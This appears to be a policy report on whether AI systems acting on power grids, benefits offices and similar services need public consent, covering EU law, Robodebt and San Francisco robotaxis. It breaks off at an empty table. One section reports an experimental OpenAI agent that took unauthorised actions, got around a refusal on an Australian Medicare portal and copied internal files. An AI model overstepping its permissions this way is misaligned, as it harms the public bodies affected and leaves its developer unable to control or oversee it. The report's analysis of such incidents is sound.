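# Is public consent needed before AI systems act on critical infrastructure?

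## AI systems on critical infrastructure and the meanings of public consent

Critical infrastructure consists of the services whose failure would quickly harm a large population, such as electricity, drinking water, transport, hospitals and payments. Operators of these services have used statistical models and automatic control for many years. They are now adding AI systems that learn from data, including some AI agents, which can act through other software or equipment as well as answer questions. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), expect American infrastructure to rely increasingly on AI, including in the industrial control systems that run physical equipment. Operators have rarely asked the people who depend on these services for their consent. Whether they must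 ask depends partly on law, partly on moral philosophy, and partly on what people think when asked.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a law on keeping vital services running, defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system necessary for an "essential service". A service is essential if it is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive's annex covers eleven sectors and includes energy, transport, drinking water, banking, food distribution and healthcare providers. The test is what people lose when the service stops, so hospitals count as well as power stations.

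Benefits offices are harder to classify as critical infrastructure. The annex has an entry for public administration, but it covers only central-government bodies, as each member state defines them, and doesn't name benefits offices. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, lists critical infrastructure and access to essential services and benefits as separate high-risk areas under the EU's AI Act. This report includes benefits offices under the test of consequence, because a household that lives on a disability payment may have only a few days' margin when the payment stops, and a fault in a national benefits system could stop payments to a great many households in the same week.

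The wider usage obscures a difference between a power grid, whose failure can affect a whole area at once, and a benefits system, which makes a separate decision about each claimant. A benefits office could therefore, in principle, let each claimant choose a human caseworker, but a grid operator cannot supply power to one house without involving the AI system.

### Three degrees of action

The stakes of using an AI system in a control room depend on what it can do without human approval. The least autonomous systems only advise. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning that can give control-room staff recommendations in real time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, an advisory tool already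 used in the control room of an electricity transmission company. It offers staff several plans for relieving overloaded lines within the next 24 hours and shows the advantages and disadvantages of each. Staff choose a plan and carry it out themselves.

An AI system that only advises people can still cause harm, because staff who rely on it may miss whatever it misses. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples for the AI Act and refers to draft guidelines. One of its high-risk examples is a system that detects anomalies on the grid to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown.

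At the next degree, the system acts after a person approves. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes how this could work. Software monitors the live grid for overloads and failed lines, and an AI agent proposes remedies in under three seconds, with a projection of each one's effects. A staff member confirms one, and the software applies it. Researchers originally trained this agent for fully autonomous control, so it would need no new training to act alone if the confirmation step were removed.

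So how much an AI system does on its own depends on how the operator deploys it, and can't be determined just from which software the operator bought. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues more generally that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, and that a very capable agent may still have to consult someone before each step.

At the highest degree, the system acts alone, meaning that no person approves the action beforehand. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights accordingly. People may still be watching, and in the fullest form of AI control that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe, staff set the tasks and can take over when something fails.

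Engineers have drawn finer scales than this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Three degrees are probably enough for questions of consent, because what matters most is whether a person stands between the system's choice and its effect. An agent may operate at two degrees if it handles routine switching alone but waits for approval before anything drastic, so each type of action has to be described separately.

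In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and several partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. The voluntary guidance adds that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

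Human approval in this sense is easy to confuse with public consent. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, approval comes from the agent's "user", which they define as whoever issues the request, whether a person or another AI system. On a power grid, the user is the control room, not the people who lose power in an outage.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. An electricity operator with 2 million customers installs an AI agent. In an emergency the agent may reroute power and cut off whole districts, and it needs no prior approval from any person. ("Operator" means throughout the body that runs a service and decides to put an AI system to work on it, and never the staff at the desks.)

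The operator could have decent reasons. Overloaded lines can set off a chain of failures that ends in a large blackout, and cutting off one district quickly may save the rest. If the district must be cut off within twenty seconds and a person needs two minutes to decide, requiring that person's approval means the district stays connected and the blackout happens.

When an AI agent cuts power to a district, it may endanger residents, such as someone who uses a breathing machine at home. Exposing people to a chance of harm that they did not choose is called risk imposition. The operator was already doing this before it bought the agent, because its staff also cut off districts in emergencies. The agent changes the speed of the cuts, the rule for choosing districts, and possibly the kind of mistakes made. Anyone who thinks the agent needs the residents' consent has to explain why the staff did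 not need it, or concede that they did.

### Why leaving is hard

Residents in the invented example cannot opt out of the AI system the way a shopper can delete an app that uses one. In many places a household can change its electricity supplier, but the new supplier sends the bill while the electricity still arrives over the same wires, controlled by the same agent. The European Union's annex likewise lists suppliers separately from the companies that run the distribution and transmission networks. People who own a roof and can afford solar panels and a battery can partly escape, but they still depend on the local hospital and traffic lights, which remain on the grid.

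A benefits office has no physical network, but its claimants are in much the same position. Only one office has the power to pay them, so they can't refuse its AI system without giving up the income. Some could move to another city or country, but the burden would be out of proportion to the complaint.

In ordinary markets, people's continued use of a service is fairly good evidence that they agree to it. It is weaker evidence for electricity, because people need electricity and would keep paying the same even if they all objected to the AI agent.

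### What "public consent" can mean

Public consent is agreement to a deployment by the people it affects, given beforehand, either individually or through a collective procedure. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that AI agents in general need some form of group consent when they act for several parties, and that they also affect bystanders who never dealt with them. Nearly everyone who depends on a power grid is a bystander in this sense.

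The most demanding reading of public consent requires each person's own agreement. Doctors seek this before surgery. In its full form it is informed consent, which means the person understands what is proposed and has a reasonable alternative, though people dispute when such agreement is valid. If 2 million customers each had to agree, one refusal would stop the agent for everybody.

A referendum does not require unanimity and lets a majority bind the rest. Approval by elected representatives does the same indirectly. Both are forms of democratic authorisation, meaning permission given through a procedure in which those governed have equal influence.

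Approval by representatives can mean two different things, though. A legislature might pass a statute that allows this operator's agent to cut off districts under stated conditions. Or it might have passed a law decades ago that lets the operator manage emergencies as it sees fit, which the operator now interprets as covering the agent. Representatives gave permission in both cases, but they considered an AI agent only in the first.

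*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) leans towards explicit consent. It proposes that a political community should itself adopt the rules that bind an AI model, publish its reasons and keep the power to amend the rules. This could be done through municipal bodies and industry codes under a regulator's supervision, with thresholds of importance to exclude trivial matters. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues from American constitutional law that AI systems with public functions need lawful delegation and must be accountable to those they govern. That argument fits a state benefits agency better than a privately owned grid, because its standard applies to instruments of public rule. Both works look for authority in public institutions, and neither requires the individual consent of every resident.

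A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, often chosen by lot, who study a question and then give a judgment. Fifty residents with a few weekends and good briefings could come to understand emergency power cuts far better than 2 million voters will. But they have no obvious standing to agree on behalf of the other residents unless a legislature or those residents gave it to them. Discussion also doesn't always produce one answer. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, reports studies in Montreal in which residents judged images of streets. Structured deliberation brought their views closer together on some criteria, but they still disagreed on others.

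A local veto would let each district refuse for itself, which has some appeal because the harm is local. But opting out doesn't reduce the shortage in an emergency. If the riverside district refuses to be on the list, the agent has to cut more elsewhere, which raises the risk to neighbouring districts that may have agreed to a smaller risk.

The absence of protest is the weakest candidate for public consent. It is a form of tacit consent, meaning agreement inferred from conduct such as continuing to use a service. Silence can be some evidence of agreement when people know about a proposal and could easily object, but the silence of residents who have never heard of the agent does not show that they consent.

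Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give if they were reasonable and informed, whether or not anyone asked them. Perhaps every sensible resident would want an agent that prevents blackouts. That may be a good argument for installing it, but it isn't public consent in the sense above, because nobody has agreed to anything.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

Acceptance is willingness to tolerate or use something. People can accept an agent that no one asked them about, as most accept the software that already balances their grid. They can also consent to something through a vote and then complain about it for years. A finding that 70 per cent of customers "have no problem with" the agent would be evidence of acceptance, but it would not show that the operator had obtained their permission.

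Legitimacy is the moral right to hold a power, which is different from using the power well. An agent could pick the right district every time even if the operator had no right to give it the choice, and proper authorisation does not guarantee that an agent will pick well. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a power is rightly held. Surveys and experiments measure this belief, which can be wrong in either direction. Residents may trust an operator that has broken the law, or distrust one that did everything a fair procedure could require.

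*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) shows how easily reliance can be confused with consent. It claims that AI gains legitimacy in its own way, because "we delegate our judgment to it", and it classes reliance on AI outputs as authority based on consent. This has some plausibility for a doctor who chooses to use a diagnostic tool. In the electricity case, though, the operator, not the residents, did the delegating, and the residents' reliance on the result shows at most that they need power. The paper itself calls apparent neutrality and demonstrated efficiency "brittle foundations" for authority. That seems right, but it is also a reason to doubt that they confer legitimacy at all.

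### Whose agreement, to what, and when

Five parties might decide about the agent in the invented example. The developer determines what the agent can do and which degrees of action it supports. The operator chooses to install it and sets its permissions. A regulator may have the power to forbid it or attach conditions, and a legislature can pass laws that bind all of them. The residents live with the results of these decisions.

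Guidance for infrastructure tends to address operators. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC includes a fictional assessment of an AI system for maintaining a generator, which lists the operations team, maintenance staff and equipment owners as key stakeholders, but not customers. That is reasonable for a maintenance tool, and the agencies state that they leave wider ethical questions aside. NIST invites the "broader community" to contribute to its planned profile for critical infrastructure, but the stated aim is to give infrastructure sectors more confidence to deploy AI agents, which is different from getting the consent of the people those sectors serve.

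What the agreement covers matters as much as who gives it. Residents might agree to AI in the control room but not to letting it act alone. Or they might accept that it acts alone and care only about how it ranks districts for power cuts, for instance whether it spares the district with the hospital or the one with the factories. Residents cannot agree to each cut separately if it has to happen within seconds, so they can only agree beforehand to a rule or a grant of authority.

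The timing of consent matters because an AI system can change after the public agrees to it. Developers update models, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model can become less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concludes that consent to AI agents cannot be static. It also matters whether an operator asks before it signs the contract, when a refusal would disrupt little, or a week before launch, when everyone has reasons to say yes.

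The question is whether the residents must agree, directly or through a procedure that gives them equal influence, before the operator lets the agent cut off districts without human approval. If they must, the report also has to consider which procedure is adequate and whether their agreement lapses when the agent, its rules or its powers change.

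## Who authorised the systems already in use, and what went wrong

ERCOT's machine learning and the GridOptions tool only advise control-room staff, unlike the agent in the invented example. A grid operator can adopt a tool like that much as it would buy any other software. ERCOT published a white paper, so Texans could have found out about its machine learning, but publishing the paper did not amount to asking customers for permission.

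Health care and benefits are easier to examine in Australia, where agencies publish statements about their use of AI and two failures are well documented. One failure involved a crude formula and the other an advanced AI agent.

### Clinics and benefits offices

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The Australian Department of Health (2026) described a "rapid uptake" of scribes in clinical settings, in a note for an April meeting that it released under freedom of information law. The released papers also warn that the output of generative AI affects patient safety and the quality of the data in digital health records. A scribe acts only after approval if the doctor reads the draft before saving it, but a doctor may read less carefully at the end of a long day.

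Consent is unusually easy to arrange for an AI medical scribe because it handles one conversation at a time. The doctor can ask the patient in the room. If the patient says no, the doctor can write the notes by hand, and the patient still gets treated. This is close to informed consent in the full sense.

Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits and runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, is introducing AI tools for its staff. According to the Independent Advisory Board (2026), which advises the responsible minister, the agency reported in February that it was consulting staff about the tools. Board members wanted staff to be properly trained and the use of AI to take account of First Nations perspectives. The board's record of that discussion mentions no consultation with claimants.

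Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* sets out what the agency uses automation and AI for. The agency promises to review the statement at least once a year and after any major change. Claimants who read it learn about decisions the agency has already made.

The Department of Veterans' Affairs has been fairly open about its small AI experiments, which it authorised itself. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search* reports that the department put a search tool on its website that uses an OpenAI model to summarise public information about benefits. The tool has no access to internal systems and stores no personal data. The department also built a trial tool that extracts medical details from the documents veterans send with their claims. This tool is closer to the decisions on claims, and a missed diagnosis could cost a veteran money.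 Both tools only provide information, and staff still decide the claims.

IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* covers an official review of whether Australian agencies disclose automated decision-making. Ten agencies had legal authority to automate decisions but did not mention automated decision-making in the information they must publish. Another nine mentioned it without confirming whether they used it. One regulator stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both can be true if the fee calculator isn't AI, but the statement would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether a machine was making decisions.

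These nineteen agencies did not tell the public whether they automate decisions, and disclosure is a much weaker test than consent. The fee calculator also shows why a rule that covers only "AI" may miss many automated systems. Such a rule would not have covered the most harmful automated system in recent Australian government.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme for collecting debts from welfare recipients, and it used no machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, traced it to a proposal from the Department of Human Services. The Minister for Social Services put the proposal forward as a budget measure in 2015. Human Services started a pilot that year and later expanded it, looking for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

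Its central calculation, income averaging, was simple enough to do by hand. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a yearly figure. The system divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights when she was claiming, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 and to owe some of her benefits back. The method is accurate for people with steady earnings, but people on benefits often don't have them, which is frequently why they are claiming.

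When the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. This was the highest of the three degrees of action, and the system reached it using simple arithmetic.

The same article puts the unlawful notices at more than A$1.7 billion. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, which probably includes people who received a notice but never paid. That statement comes from a Labor government describing its opponents' scheme. Its account of which ministers ignored which warnings therefore deserves some caution, but the basic facts aren't in dispute.

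The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The government ended it in 2020 and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims. According to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024), the government also reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised.

Holmes reported in July 2023, after hearing 115 witnesses. She found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. She called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). She also criticised two watchdogs, the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The inquiry heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Holmes recommended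 that some individuals be investigated for possible offences.

In one sense the public's representatives authorised Robodebt, since an elected minister proposed it and successive budgets expanded it. But the scheme broke the rules for assessing income in the Social Security Act, which were the most specific instructions Parliament had given. Anyone who relies on approval by representatives therefore has to say which of their acts counts, and a budget line seems a poor choice when it conflicts with a statute.

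It is less clear what consent would have done. If recipients could have insisted on a human assessment, those who did would probably have escaped the worst errors, unless the assessor also used averaging. A referendum might well have approved the scheme, because most voters weren't on benefits and recovering overpayments sounds reasonable to people who haven't had the formula explained to them.

Services Australia concluded that it should consult people earlier. Its chief executive, David Hazlehurst, told The Canberra Times in *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates* that the agency now tests ideas "with stakeholders, with the public early" instead of polishing them before revealing them. Early testing might have found the flaw in averaging, because anyone with irregular work could have pointed it out, but the agency would still have been free to reject that advice.

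### Robotaxis in San Francisco

People in San Francisco had a chance to object to driverless taxis before the decision, but a state regulator overruled them. Two state bodies license the taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether they may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The city has to deal with the resulting traffic but issues neither permit.

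On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. City transport officials and the fire department had objected. Firefighters had logged dozens of incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews. The commission heard hours of public comment from residents on both sides. Some disabled residents supported the expansion because the cars let them travel alone.

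A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials also complained that the company had not at first shown them the part of the video that showed the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The utilities commission suspended its own permit for Cruise, and the company soon stopped driverless service across the country. General Motors, Cruise's owner, gave up on the robotaxi business in December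 2024.

Waymo kept its permits and opened its San Francisco service to anyone in June 2024. The state retained the power to issue permits.

The city was right that the cars could obstruct emergency crews, and the commission should probably have given its evidence more weight. Some supporters of a local veto cite these events as proof that the city was right overall, but it objected to both companies and only Cruise lost its permits. Cruise was also running driverless cars in San Francisco before August 2023, under narrower permissions, so a refusal that month would have left some of them on the road and might or might not have prevented the October crash.

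The case does show that state officials could withdraw permission within weeks of a serious accident, once they had the video. The ability to stop a deployment is valuable even when nobody consulted the public at the start, but it depends on the company telling the regulator what happened and on the regulator being able to switch the service off without hurting the people who rely on it. San Francisco still had buses and ordinary taxis, whereas a city that had handed emergency control of its grid to an AI agent and let its trained staff go could not withdraw permission so easily.

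### The Medicare portal

The 2026 incident at Services Australia differs from both earlier cases because no operator had deployed the system that caused it. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products and that it didn't intend to release. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agent had trouble finding the figure and then "took actions that we had not authorised it to take".

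Those actions included getting into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics website. The agent copied internal files and aggregate figures. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records, and the system that handles Medicare claims was not involved. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". That seems a fair description of the damage, but the agent had worked around a refusal on a government system, and neither its developer nor the operator noticed at the time.

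Documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show that the news travelled slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in chronological order. It uses Australian time, which is why some other accounts date the access itself to 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
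| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's cyber security staff find the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | Senior advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, get a briefing |
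| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

The public learned of the access about fourteen weeks after it happened. By then, OpenAI had known about it for at least six weeks, and the government had had the email for two weeks.

Some of the government's delay was ordinary checking. But by 18 September the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, was planning to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, and a staffer in the minister's office was asking whether the company would go public. Keeping quiet about a weakness until it is fixed can be justified, but the portal had been offline for three days by then, so there was much less reason for secrecy unless staff feared that other systems had the same problem.

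The first accounts also needed correcting. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys). A briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. But according to IT-Online, OpenAI's later public statement included credentials among the things the model retrieved. Officials relied on the developer for much of what they knew about the breach.

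In that statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology in person at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

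Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it now thought it was better to tell people early, even with incomplete information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

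KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that, according to Kwon, staff chose the inbox because they had seen a technical problem and wanted to reach technical counterparts. He said live monitoring had since let the company report another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian government systems. Both companies said they would welcome a duty to report.

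On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) says that Australia "will require" companies to report breaches, with a new regulator to enforce penalties and a bill due in parliament in 2027. The review's wording is weaker. Recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no reporting rule and no start date. Until the bill passes, the firm commitment to mandatory reporting rests on what Albanese said at a press conference.

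Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the review also suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government has withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested the reason was national security. OpenAI seems unlikely to face a penalty. Head Topics' news digest *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

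The official response has had little to do with consent. The *Terms of Reference* that the prime minister's department (PM&C) set for the review cover reporting, coordination inside government, the duties of AI firms, the adequacy of the law and network security. They don't cover what the public should have been told, or whether anyone should have a say before a developer releases an experimental agent onto the live internet.

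That last decision is the one that exposed other people to risk, and OpenAI made it alone. If Australians had voted in May on every AI system that Services Australia planned to install, the vote would not have covered this agent, because Services Australia never planned to install it. Rules about consent usually address the operator, on the assumption that the operator decides what acts on its service. That assumption is wrong when an agent arrives from someone else's training run. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, which does more to protect Australians than a vote on Services Australia's software would have done.

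### Who gets the strongest models for defence

If agents can break into public services by accident, operators have good reason to find their own weaknesses first. Some new models are very good at finding software flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers. Developers have responded by restricting access. Anthropic, for instance, first released its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations, to give defenders a head start.

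The developer chooses which defenders get access to the model. It presumably considers how many people depend on an organisation's software and whether the organisation can keep the model secure. These criteria are sensible, but a private company is still deciding which populations get extra protection. If a water company with access finds a flaw in a widely used program, the repair eventually reaches everyone who uses it, but finding a mistake in how its own pumps connect to the internet helps only its own customers. People served by a neighbouring company remain exposed.

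How much this matters depends on how useful the models are, and Australian officials have sent mixed signals about that. The Department of Home Affairs told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. It advised them to fix long-neglected basics. The Medicare portal supports that advice, since it was an old system that staff were soon considering retiring. A few days after the breach became public, the government ordered departments to review their outdated systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports.

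In October, several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, then argued that the government should use AI to find vulnerabilities before others do. Some security agencies go further and want Australia to let leading developers train models in the country, so that the government gains "access and influence" over them. On this view, a country gets access by offering the developer something in return, and a poorer country with an equally fragile grid may have less to offer.

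Developers' choices about which operators to admit receive little outside review, if any. The regulator that Albanese announced would oversee security controls, identify serious risks and evaluate models independently, but he did not list reviewing these choices among its tasks. A regulator that already knows which services are fragile would be well placed to review them, and could do so without asking 2 million customers to assess a security programme whose details have to stay secret.

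### Data centres and social licence

Training models in Australia would require large data centres, and residents do have some power over these. A data centre needs land, electricity, cooling and usually a permit, so people nearby can object to the noise or the demand for water, and a planning authority can impose conditions or refuse the permit.

A planning permit for a data centre generally covers the building's effects on its surroundings, not the computing done inside it. The same building might run a film-streaming service this year and an agent that controls a power grid next year. The planning authority hears nearby residents on the cooling fans, but not the people who depend on the grid, who may live on another continent.

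The two issues have become linked in Australian politics. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach intensified scrutiny of data-centre approvals and of the industry's "social licence", meaning a community's continuing willingness to tolerate a company or an industry. Nobody issues a social licence, and there is no agreed way to tell when a company has lost it. Albanese has said that the social licence for AI has slipped, according to Head Topics.

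As this report uses the terms, social licence is a kind of acceptance. It can make a government cautious about approving a site, and it may lead the developer to behave better. But blocking a data centre is an imprecise way to influence an AI system. The agent that entered the Medicare portal probably ran on computers outside Australia, so refusing every data centre in the country would not have stopped it. People may fight data centres because building them is the only thing the industry has to ask the public about.

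The national AI standards that the government is drafting should apply to both AI companies and data-centre operators. The government could write them so that the same process covers a data centre's site and what runs inside it.

### How far the failures can be trusted as evidence

Robodebt, the Cruise crash and the Medicare portal are well documented because they went wrong. The royal commission into Robodebt, for example, held 303 hours of hearings. If an operator installed an AI tool without asking anyone and it has since prevented blackouts, the only public account may be a line in an annual report. So nobody can estimate from these cases how often unauthorised or unannounced systems cause harm.

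Some failures also stay hidden, so the bias runs in both directions. Services Australia might not have discovered the breach of its portal. Robodebt ran for about four years before a court ruled on it, despite repeated complaints. If an advisory tool made control-room staff slightly worse at spotting faults, the problem would be even harder to detect, because the staff would get the blame.

The three cases are also weak evidence about consent in particular. In each, nobody obtained the agreement of the people affected and something bad followed, but nobody obtained it for Waymo's expansion either, or for most of the software these services already run on. Showing that consent would have helped requires explaining how the people asked would have learned of the specific danger and why they would have refused. Such an explanation is fairly plausible for Robodebt, where anyone with irregular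 earnings could see the flaw. It is less plausible for the Cruise crash, because the city's objections were not based on the sequence of events involved. In the Medicare portal case, there was no proposal for anyone to consent to.

Safeguards more ordinary than public consent would have helped in each case: a minister who followed legal advice, a robotaxi that stayed where it had stopped, an agent without live internet access. None of these requires a vote, which weakens the case for consent if its only purpose is to prevent accidents. Others think people are entitled to a say over risks to their own lives even when asking them would not have changed the decision, and accident records can't settle whether that view is right.

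## What the law requires before deployment

Legislatures can give people a right to a say over AI systems on infrastructure, but mostly they have not. A law can require residents' agreement, which lets them stop the system; consultation, which lets them comment while someone else decides; or notice, which means only that they are told. For AI in infrastructure, EU and American law usually requires notice or nothing, and any consultation tends to be about something else, such as the price of electricity.

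### The infrastructure category in the EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and its second point is critical infrastructure. This point covers "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

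Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, was meant to narrow the term. An AI system now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. The provider, usually the developer, determines the system's purpose, so the company selling an agent has some influence over which rules apply to the agent.

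The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret the high-risk category narrowly. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald calls it a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The Commission gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, and some are hard to tell apart. An anomaly detector that supports shutdown decisions is high-risk, but one that warns the control room of a coming outage is not, because it is one precaution among several and staff decide what to do.

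The Commission also places a tool that forecasts grid imbalances outside the category. It accepts that a malfunction could affect the electricity supply, but finds no direct link between the tool and the harm. That is hard to reconcile with the new rule on malfunctions unless "endanger" means something fairly immediate. An agent that cuts off supply to districts by itself should fall within the category on any of these readings.

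### Who gets told

The Act calls the operator the "deployer" of the AI system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the whole amended Act, shows the deployer's duties. None of these duties requires the consent of the people who depend on the service.

An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, so the control-room staff learn of the agent in advance. Residents have a weaker case for being told. Deployers must inform people when a system in Annex III makes or assists decisions "related to natural persons". That clearly covers a decision on a benefit claim, but it may not cover a decision to disconnect a power line, even though the line supplies people's homes. The residents' argument would be stronger if the agent used a list of homes with medical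 equipment to choose which line to cut.

Article 27 could have filled some of this gap, but it expressly exempts the critical-infrastructure category. For other high-risk systems, it requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them and how people can complain, then send the results to the national authority. The July amendment simplified the paperwork for these assessments but kept the exemption.

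The exemption for critical infrastructure probably reflects the idea that fundamental rights are at stake mainly when a system judges individuals. But a power-cut rule that always spares the business district and never the poorer suburbs also raises questions of equal treatment. Unlike a benefits office, a grid operator doesn't have to write such questions down before it starts using AI. Even where Article 27 requires an assessment, it doesn't require the deployer to consult the affected groups.

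Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database that is largely open to the public, but infrastructure systems go in national registers. It doesn't specify whether the public can read those registers. If a provider concludes that its Annex III system is not high-risk, under an exception for systems that pose little risk, it must still register that system in the EU database, and this rule has no exception for infrastructure. Read literally, Article 49 would therefore put a low-risk grid tool in the EU database but not an agent that can black out a suburb.

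### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to the European Union's explanatory text, this exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. An operator could therefore install an agent in 2029 and have none of these duties, if the developer had sold the first copy in time and had not significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

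The concession may be smaller than it looks, because developers update AI agents often. Much will depend on whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change to its design.

### More consent for a trial than for deployment?

The Act does require informed consent in one situation that could involve infrastructure. Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. Under Article 61, the provider must first get "freely-given informed consent" from the subjects of the test. The provider has to tell them what the test is for, how long it will last, and how they can ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. It must also document their consent and give them a copy.

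| | Trial under Articles 60 and 61 | Deployment in the infrastructure category |
|---|---|---|
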